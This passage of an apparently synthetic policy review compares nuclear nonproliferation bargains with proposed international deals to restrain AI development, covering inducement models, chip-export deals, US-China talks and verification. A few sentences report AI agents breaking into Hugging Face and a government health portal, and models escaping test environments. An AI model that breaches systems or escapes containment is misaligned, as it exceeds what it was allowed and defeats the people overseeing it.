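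| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The United States will defend them only if they spend more | 2.18 |
| The United States abandons them or withdraws its forces regardless | 2.35 |

A conditional threat raised support less than an unconditional withdrawal did, which is consistent with Gerzhoy's view that a threat must come with a promise, because an ally that can keep its protection by complying has less reason to build a substitute. Support stayed below the middle of the scale in every situation. But the sample was small, the events were hypothetical, and the threat concerned military budgets. The survey does not show whether a threat would stop a nuclear programme that had already begun.

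Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, compares conditional threats to withdraw with actual withdrawal as ways to make allies pay for their own defence. It finds that threats work nearly as well as withdrawal when allies take them seriously and face a strong enemy, but are likely to fail if allies do not believe that the United States would leave. Withdrawal may be more likely to make an ally want nuclear weapons, though the think tank doubts that it necessarily would.

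Another, potentially more important change is that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw now argue that nuclear weapons in friendly countries might serve American interests. Alliance coercion requires a patron that plainly objects to the ally's bomb. An ally that expects Washington to tolerate one has little reason to fear losing American protection. Miller's data end in 2000 and Petrovics's in 2012, and American governments opposed most allied programmes for much of the time they cover, so neither dataset is a good guide to what would happen if that opposition faded.

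### Motive or dependence

The record has two broad explanations. One is that protection and rewards remove a state's reasons for wanting a bomb. Bleek and Lorber's result supports this, as do Reiter's on deployed weapons and Petrovics's on cooperation. The other, held by Miller and Gerzhoy, is that states still want a bomb but give it up because they depend on a patron that can punish them. In the bargaining model, the first explanation is about the value of a bomb and the second is mostly about the cost of building one.

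Protection and the risk of losing benefits are hard to separate as explanations for restraint because both come from the same alliance. A country with American troops and American reactors has less need for a bomb and more to lose by building one. It should show restraint under either explanation, so finding that such countries usually abstain doesn't show which one is correct.

Cases in which protection and exposure to punishment changed separately would provide better evidence. If reassurance is enough, an ally should end its programme when its patron strengthens protection without making threats. West Germany is evidence against this, since it remained interested in a bomb while American protection was growing. If dependence is enough, a dependent ally should stop even as its protection weakens. Taiwan did so in 1977 and again in 1988, which is probably the best evidence for the dependence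 explanation. Libya and North Korea are evidence against it, because they did not depend on the United States but made concessions when it offered benefits, though both also had reason to fear attack.

The American laws of the late 1970s offer another test of Miller's argument, because they made punishment more likely without making any ally safer. Researchers could compare countries that had similar guarantees but different amounts of American trade and nuclear fuel. If Miller is right, interest in nuclear weapons should have fallen most in the countries that relied most on that trade and fuel.

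States such as Sweden, which considered a bomb but never built one, would also be useful to study, because their archives may record why. Thomas Jonter searched the archives and found no evidence of the secret American security guarantee that many people believe led Sweden to give up its programme in the 1960s, according to Knopf's workshop report. He thinks that informal hints from American officers mattered, along with Sweden's reliance on American nuclear technology and its wish to conform to the new norm against proliferation. Even with good records, the effects of protection and dependence can be hard to separate.

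The two sides are closer on several practical points than their theories suggest. Miller and Lanoszka both find that it is easier to prevent a programme than to stop one, which fits the bargaining model's result that a state must be offered more to give up a programme it has already spent money on. Gerzhoy and Mehta, who put more weight on threats than Petrovics does, still think a threat needs to come with a promise or reward. The participants in Knopf's workshop doubted that assurances alone would decide many cases, but thought they could help as part of a larger offer. They also noticed that governments cared about fair treatment and about whether the patron had kept its earlier promises.

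Even Miller (2019), who makes the best case for sanctions, urges governments to make sanctions relief prompt and valuable after a state gives in, for example by offering export credits and clear legal rules to companies that want to return. He adds that governments may also have to lift sanctions imposed over other disputes, which the United States did not do under its nuclear agreement with Iran.

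## Proposals to trade benefits for restraint in AI, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have suggested that countries leading in artificial intelligence (AI) could reward others for forgoing its most dangerous forms. No government has publicly accepted such a bargain, so there are no outcomes to count, unlike with nuclear programmes. The evidence consists of a formal model, several proposals, American deals over AI chips and a new dialogue between the United States and China.

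### A leader, a laggard and a decisive discovery

*The IAEA Solution* presents a model that Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager developed at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. The title refers to the agency that inspects NPT members and helps them with civilian nuclear technology. In the model, a leader and a laggard compete for a technology that will give a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Their research also yields useful lesser discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides. The laggard can agree not to pursue the decisive technology if the leader shares some of the lesser discoveries. No court enforces this agreement, and if either side breaks it, both go back to racing.

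Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 more than losing it. The discoveries the leader could share are worth 20 to the laggard, and the leader would lose 20 by sharing them, because it would no longer have exclusive use of them. The leader would also lose 5 to accidents in a race. The laggard would just break even on its own research, so all it would gain by racing is its chance of winning, p.

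The laggard accepts the deal if 20 ≥ 100p

The leader keeps sharing if 100p + 5 ≥ 20

The laggard accepts only if its chance of winning is at most 20 percent, and the leader keeps sharing only if the laggard's chance is at least 15 percent.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of a race to the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 | The leader will not give up 20 to avoid a loss of 15 |
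| 18% | 18 | 23 | Both prefer the deal |
| 30% | 30 | 35 | The laggard will not give up 30 for 20 |

At 18 percent, the laggard gains 2 from the deal and the leader gains 3. Together, they gain the 5 that would have been lost to accidents in a race. Any other gain for one side is a loss for the other, so there would be almost no room for a deal if the leader saw no danger in racing. If the leader would lose 20 or more to accidents, it would share even with a laggard that had no chance of winning.

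The leader also has to care a great deal about winning. If victory were worth only 10 more than defeat, even certain defeat would leave the leader only 15 worse off, including the harm from accidents, so it would keep its discoveries to itself.

The range between 15 and 20 percent is narrow partly because the illustration has a single fixed package. A laggard with a 10 percent chance would accept discoveries worth 12, and the leader would gain by sharing them. Negotiators could adjust the package, but only if the two sides roughly agreed on the laggard's chances. A laggard that believes it has a 30 percent chance wants discoveries worth at least 30, while a leader that puts the chance at 10 percent will offer no more than 15.

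The leader and the laggard may also disagree about what is at stake. If the laggard thinks defeat would endanger its independence, it might value winning at 400 instead of 100. It would then accept 20 only if its chance of winning were 5 percent or less, and a leader whose stakes had not changed would not share with a competitor that weak.

### Why sharing knowledge can work where cash fails

Suppose the leader offers the laggard cash instead, in instalments worth 20 in total. The laggard's 18 percent chance of winning is worth 18, so it accepts and stops its research. The leader continues, and the gap widens. By the time the leader has paid 5, the laggard would have only a 5 percent chance if it started again. The leader would now lose 10 from a race, which is less than the 15 it still owes, so it stops paying. The laggard ends up with the 5 it received and a chance worth another 5, whereas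 racing from the start would have been worth 18. If the laggard foresees this, it refuses the deal.

The same commitment problem arose in the nuclear bargaining model, where a state that surrendered its equipment could no longer make the patron keep paying. If the leader paid the full 20 in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Sharing discoveries avoids this problem by keeping the laggard within reach of the leader. If the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, the gap stays the same. The laggard would still have about an 18 percent chance of winning a renewed race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. *The IAEA Solution* concludes that sharing can therefore work when the leader cannot credibly promise to pay.

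The leader takes a risk in keeping its competitor close. It has to find discoveries to share that are valuable to the laggard but do not bring the decisive technology much nearer. This may be difficult in AI because a better method of training a model for office work may also help to train a more dangerous one.

Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. In the illustration, the leader would lose 23 by racing a laggard with an 18 percent chance of winning, and 20 by sharing. It could therefore tolerate secret research that gave the laggard up to a 3 percent chance of winning, but not a hidden programme as large as the open one. Some inspection would still be necessary, but only to detect large-scale cheating.

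The agreement protects the laggard only until the leader has the decisive technology. After that, the laggard can no longer threaten to compete for it, and the leader can stop sharing benefits. The model has no way to enforce promises about how the leader would treat the laggard afterwards, so a laggard that accepts the deal must believe that the benefits it receives before that point are worth more than its chance of winning.

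### Access, chips and guarantees

The best-known proposal for a coalition built on such rewards is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Its name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology when the United States led the field. O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI in a similar way. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that might otherwise miss out, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

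O'Keefe asks for less than renunciation. Members could still build advanced AI if they followed common safety rules, and the benefits would compensate them for that burden. This makes the offer easier to accept, but most of the countries it would attract are far behind the United States. In the illustration's terms, they have almost no chance of winning, so the United States would share with them mainly to prevent accidents and keep dangerous systems from spreading. China, the closest competitor, would be outside the coalition at first.

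*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is a GovAI report on what a leading country could offer others. The country could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money those systems earn. The report distinguishes three reasons for sharing: to help poorer countries grow, to let them shape the technology themselves, and to advance the leading country's own foreign policy. A country with the third aim could make access conditional on following safety rules.

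These benefits differ in what the recipient would have left if the patron broke its promise.

| Benefit | What the recipient has if the patron stops | Risk to the patron |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to an advanced model | Nothing | Misuse, though the patron can monitor use and cut it off |
| AI chips | The chips already delivered, which age within a few years | Resale, or training of dangerous models |
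| Training methods or a copy of a model | Everything already shared | It cannot take them back |
| A share of profits | Past payments | The money could fund competing research |

A patron would probably prefer to offer online access, because it could withdraw that access at any time. A recipient that had closed its own AI programme would therefore have little protection if the patron changed its mind. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, the recipient should insist on knowledge or equipment that would let it restart the programme.

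Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use such dependence to force unrelated concessions. They also point out that markets may spread the benefits without any agreement. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT and its main competitors, so a government can reward restraint only with access to systems it keeps off the open market. Those systems are likely to be more dangerous, and sharing them could increase the risks the bargain was meant to reduce.

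In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) suggests letting a small number of states develop weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator, while states that abstain receive security guarantees. After eight years of United Nations talks on such weapons, governments had barely agreed on ten more days of discussion. Trager doubts that the strongest military powers would give the weapons up or accept the intrusive inspections that a ban would need.

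Trager cites the nuclear regime as a precedent for these security guarantees. But the NPT contains none, and the United States gave them mostly to allies it already wanted to defend. A country outside those alliances would give up a useful weapon for a promise that Ukraine could not get in 1994. Autonomous weapons would also be useful in small wars, where a nuclear-armed protector is least likely to intervene.

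Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely much more on control and threats. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their nonproliferation policy is aimed at terrorists and small pariah states, and it has three parts:

- tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers
- protecting the files that contain the most advanced models from theft
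- getting AI companies to build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) predicts that major powers will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This is coercion, and as with the threats Pauly studied, a state has little reason to stop its project unless it believes stopping will spare it from attack. It would also need to be confident that its rivals had stopped.

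### American chips for the United Arab Emirates

Governments already use AI chips as an inducement. American companies design most of the best ones, and exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship them to many countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers, letting the closest allies buy freely and limiting sales to most others. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended keeping some form of tiers in the replacement and using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". It warned that overly strict controls would shut American companies out of major markets, while very loose ones would allow large-scale smuggling to China.

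The clearest example of such a deal involved the United Arab Emirates. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the country's national security adviser, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. American officials feared that it would pass American technology to China. Under U.S. pressure, G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and by February 2024 it had sold its Chinese investments. In April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

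President Trump made a much larger offer when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments announced a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, and a preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to protect the technology from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The first licences under the arrangement were reportedly issued in the autumn for American companies' projects. In November the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 itself, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

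| | G42 and the UAE |
|---|---|
| What the United States asked | A break with Chinese suppliers, protection against diversion, and investment in American data centres |
| What it gave | Approval of Microsoft's partnership, then chip licences in stages |
| What outsiders can check | The size of the licences and the announced investments |
| What they cannot easily check | Whether G42 has cut all its Chinese ties, and how well it meets the security and reporting conditions |

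G42 received its own large chip licence about 21 months after it sold its Chinese holdings, although Microsoft's investment came much sooner. Licensing in stages gives the United States continuing leverage, much as reactor fuel deliveries to Taiwan did. The UAE can also hold back part of its promised investment if the licences stop. The chips already in its data centres would keep working but fall behind newer ones.

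In exchange for the chips, the United States gained the UAE's alignment against China and control over where the equipment goes. It did not ask the UAE to stop developing AI, and Emirati institutions have continued to train and release their own models, which the chips make easier. The deal shows that countries will accept conditions to get chips, but not that they would give up a technology they considered vital to their security.

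The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in computing power. If the United States enforced such a limit, the arrangement would be closer to restraint, though the limit would be far above what the Gulf states could have built without American chips.

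### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China's restraint would matter more to the United States than any other country's. The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their officials discussed it again during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

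ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements of an AI dialogue, which differ mainly in the name they give it. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage specifies which incidents would trigger a warning or calls for limits on either country's research.

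In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how the channel might work. Each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in the other country. In July, for example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

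Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda in November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

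After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but nobody has defined what involvement means, and neither side has offered a way to check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

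No reward for restraint has appeared on the dialogue's public agenda. The September summit produced benefits for both countries, including a reciprocal arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists the tariff arrangement as a separate part of an eight-point package. Neither government said the tariff cuts depended on the AI talks. Exchanging testing methods comes closest to what Stafford and Trager had in mind, since it would share useful knowledge and might prevent accidents, but neither side would stop pursuing more powerful AI in return.

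Neither government has shown much sign of wanting a larger bargain. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be nearly the most the relationship could support. In Stafford and Trager's terms, China may consider its chances too good to give up for a share of lesser discoveries, while Trump may consider the American lead too secure to be worth making concessions to protect. A serious accident could change either view by making the race look more dangerous.

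The United States has also given up some of what it could have offered China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China under licence, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The chips are less advanced than Nvidia's best but better than those it could previously sell there. The licences restrict military use, but the United States did not ask China to limit the models its companies train. It could still offer the newer chips it withholds, although they will become less of an inducement as Chinese manufacturers improve their own.

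## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to suggest how governments might control AI. They cover the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety rules within a single country. None of these categories is about the bargains that ended particular weapons programmes, so most lessons from South Korea, Ukraine or Libya have to come from the cases themselves.

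### The dispute over the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to comparing AI with nuclear technology for three reasons. AI has uses across the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is as a weapon. Bomb builders need plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They think governments should rely on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better ideas.

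The only direct reply is a comment below the article by a reader who claims to have helped establish nonproliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s. The reader argues that Horowitz and Kahn exaggerate how well suppliers controlled nuclear materials, since nine countries now have the bomb. The reader also doubts the analogy, because the superpowers knew roughly what weapons each other had and that nobody else could quickly match them, and AI has no such clarity.

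Hatz answers such objections more generally. She accepts that AI is software, that private companies lead its development and that governments disagree about its dangers. She still finds the analogy useful for describing strategic problems, warning against approaches that failed, and making it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a reward that persuaded Ukraine would also persuade China.

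Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian report on a Foreign Affairs essay, relays the argument that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to make its dangers undeniable. Advanced models have escaped from test environments, but according to the essay, such incidents probably won't create lasting political pressure. Robichaud is more hopeful in Asterisk, because nuclear controls also began weakly and grew stronger after shocks such as India's 1974 test. That took about three decades, which may be too slow for AI.

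### Dependants and a near-peer

The states that gave up nuclear programmes usually depended on their patron for things like troops, reactor fuel or recognition. Many countries now depend on American chips, and G42's break with Chinese suppliers shows that this dependence gives Washington leverage. If Lanoszka's finding about allies' economic and technological reliance holds for AI, control of chips may give a patron more leverage than troops do.

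None of the states that renounced nuclear weapons was close to matching its patron's power, but China is close to matching the United States in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

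A bargain with China has a closer precedent in the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles and warheads. Neither rewarded the other for disarming alone. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with the United States and China leading a coalition whose members all stop training the most powerful models. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or face sanctions. China's main reward would therefore be American restraint, and only the other members would receive the kind of inducements nuclear patrons offered.

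Even this would demand more of the two leaders than the NPT demanded of the superpowers, which kept their arsenals. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve the American lead. They expect rivals to reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage.

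Smaller states might accept limits on AI more readily if their patron accepted the same limits. South Korean officials resented having to give up a reprocessing plant while Japan built one. A patron that had stopped its own most dangerous AI work would have a better answer to that complaint than U.S. Ambassador Sneider did.

### Protection from the promiser

Ukraine and Libya had to accept promises from states they feared, whereas the United States protected South Korea from North Korea. China would have the same problem as Ukraine and Libya if it gave up advanced AI, because its greatest worry would be what the United States did with its lead.

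In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might attack first. They see two main obstacles. First, a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. Libya faced the second obstacle when a president who had not made the 2003 assurance went to war against Gaddafi.

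Expensive gestures made in advance do little to show that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive government would make them too. It would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it finished its AI. Patell and Guest think an escrow arrangement might work better. The United States would deposit assets and lose them if it broke its promise, but the assets might have to be enormous.

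Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also raises the possibility that AI agents could make commitments credible by carrying out complicated terms agreed in advance. But nobody can yet make an AI system's refusals fully reliable, and a rival would also need to know that the leader had no secret system without the restriction.

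Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance may be enough. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expect to catch up later, so a modest increase in its confidence could make waiting seem better than war. This argument is weaker when the bargain requires the rival to renounce AI research. A rival that agrees to stop gives up its best chance of catching up, so it would need stronger assurances than one that is asked only not to attack and can continue its research. Ukraine likewise needed stronger assurances when it was about to lose its last warheads.

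The South Korean pattern could still apply to American allies. Japan or Poland, for example, might forgo the most advanced AI in return for help against Chinese or Russian cyberattacks. They would have to trust the United States to act, but they would not be relying on the country they feared.

### Stopping and starting again

Libya shipped its centrifuges to Tennessee and could not threaten to resume when its relations with the West broke down, whereas Iran kept its centrifuges and did resume. A country that stopped training advanced AI would be more like Iran, since it would keep its engineers, its existing models and perhaps its chips. The ability to resume would give it leverage only while it could still hope to catch up, as in Stafford and Trager's model. That would not be for long if the leader in AI continued its research.

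If both countries pause AI development, one could restart too quickly for the other to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower initially makes most of its progress by copying the leader, but copying helps less as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, which gives the leader time to discover cheating and restart.

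But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. By the end of the second year, the follower would need less than six months to catch up in secret. The leader has to monitor more closely as its time to respond shrinks, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

| Assumption in Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
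| Both sides also carry out matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Gan chose the figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that a pause is hardest to maintain between nearly equal countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in the basic case. Freezing the supply of chips should help, though better training methods would still let each country do more with the chips it had.

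A country could make its renunciation harder to reverse by giving up its chips, though how much harder would depend on who supplied them. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about four months, so a country that could make or buy chips might reverse its renunciation within a year. One that relied on American exports would need American permission to do so, and would have as little leverage as Libya had after 2004.

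An AI agreement would also need rules for how it ends. Nuclear renunciation is normally meant to be permanent, but most proposals to limit AI expect development to resume once it is safer. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and its restrictions should end. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which an organisation founded at the start of that period would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A state would have to give four months' notice to leave early. The parties would have to decide in the same negotiation how long the leader would keep rewarding the follower, or the follower might lose the rewards just as the race resumed.

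### What abstaining costs along the way

Each improvement in AI can bring in revenue or strengthen an army straight away, whereas a half-built bomb earns nothing and offers no defence. Horowitz and Kahn use this difference to reject the nuclear framework altogether. The bargaining model can also account for it by assuming that states would demand more in return for forgoing AI advances than for giving up a nuclear programme.

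In the earlier illustration, a state needed a payment of at least 6 per period to forgo a bomb worth 10, and the patron gained by paying anything under 10. Suppose that AI research also earns e in every period before it produces anything decisive. This addition is not in Spaniel's model, but it changes the condition for a deal to

x ≥ v − (1 − d)c + e

If the research earns 3, the lowest payment the state will accept rises from 6 to 9, and a deal is still possible. If it earns 5, that minimum rises to 11, which is more than the patron will pay. The earnings can also fund further research, while a nuclear programme only costs money.

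The leader in AI can compensate another state with fewer resources than nuclear patrons needed, by giving it access to a model the leader has already built, though running the model still takes chips and electricity. If that access replaced 4 of the 5 that the state would have earned, the leader would have to provide only 7 in other benefits.

The agreement could also leave most existing uses of AI alone. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep using today's AI but ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The training limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many calculations. Members would keep their present income but give up the growth they expected from better models.

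Business interests may also work against an AI agreement, whereas in the nuclear cases they favoured renunciation. Taiwan's electricity programme depended on following American rules, and Libyan officials who wanted foreign investment favoured a deal. In AI, many of the companies that would benefit from international trade also expect to profit from the research an agreement would stop. Finke expects such companies to put substantial effort into getting the limits relaxed, whether or not the danger has passed.

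### What inspectors could count

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the case for monitoring them. Developers need huge amounts of computing power to train the most advanced models, large facilities are detectable, and very few companies can make the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose tracking chips from factory to user and building limits into the hardware, though they concede that some of this technology is not ready.

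| What inspectors would monitor | How it compares with fissile material |
|---|---|
| Chips | Few manufacturers, but no radiation to give away a hidden stock |
| Data centres | Large and visible, but the same building can do permitted and forbidden work |
| Model weights, the files that contain a trained model | Anyone with access can copy them, which has no nuclear parallel |
| Training methods | They spread as bomb designs did, but also reduce the number of chips needed |

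Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips are scarce enough for such a system to work. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. A. Q. Khan's network similarly sold centrifuges despite nuclear export controls. But even better-designed bombs still needed fissile material, whereas a fixed limit on computing power permits more capable models every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit regularly, which would mean reopening the bargain each time.

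The limits would also have to cover quite small facilities, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly visit a small number of specialised plants. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or the equivalent. They would also have inspectors interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to detect forbidden work on better methods.

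Model weights are even harder to control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights at a few closely guarded sites, so that inspectors could monitor every use of the model. This would not work for models whose weights companies have already released publicly.

Specialists are more optimistic about the largest systems. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable ways to check some agreements but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Those obstacles are a problem for Trager's idea of paying states to forgo autonomous weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches, ranging from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers, and acknowledge that engineers have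 yet to build or properly test many of the tools. In an earlier study, which Hatz cites, Baker concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on chips and prepared early.

Inspection also reveals secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' confidential information. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Data centres hold commercial and military information unrelated to AI training, so governments may object to inspections even if they intend to comply. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this loss of secrecy, so his agreements would probably break down sooner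 in practice.

Even if inspectors found violations of an AI agreement, someone would have to act on their findings. The IAEA reports nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. If either country broke an AI agreement, the only real penalty would be that the other resumed development.

Private companies also make the nuclear record harder to apply to AI. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that the heads of a few companies now decide when to release powerful AI. A government can promise only what it can make its companies do. South Korea's and Libya's rulers could order their own nuclear programmes to stop, but an American president would need legal authority over AI companies to do the same. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue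 that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Foreign governments may not distinguish between a state and its companies anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

The accuracy required of the inspections depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. If its value rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn expect, one hidden training run would bring only a limited advantage, so the other side could tolerate some cheating. If a single breakthrough could give its owner lasting dominance, which they do not rule out, failing to detect one project could be disastrous. A few hidden warheads would have changed little under the Soviet-American missile treaties, which set limits in the thousands, but a complete ban on the most powerful AI would have no such margin.

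Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against designing verification around the worst case. He advises governments to begin the technical work before an agreement seems politically possible, and proposes an exchange between experts on verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow would accept three. That summer the two countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI agreement might similarly begin with the largest training runs, which inspectors have the best chance of detecting.
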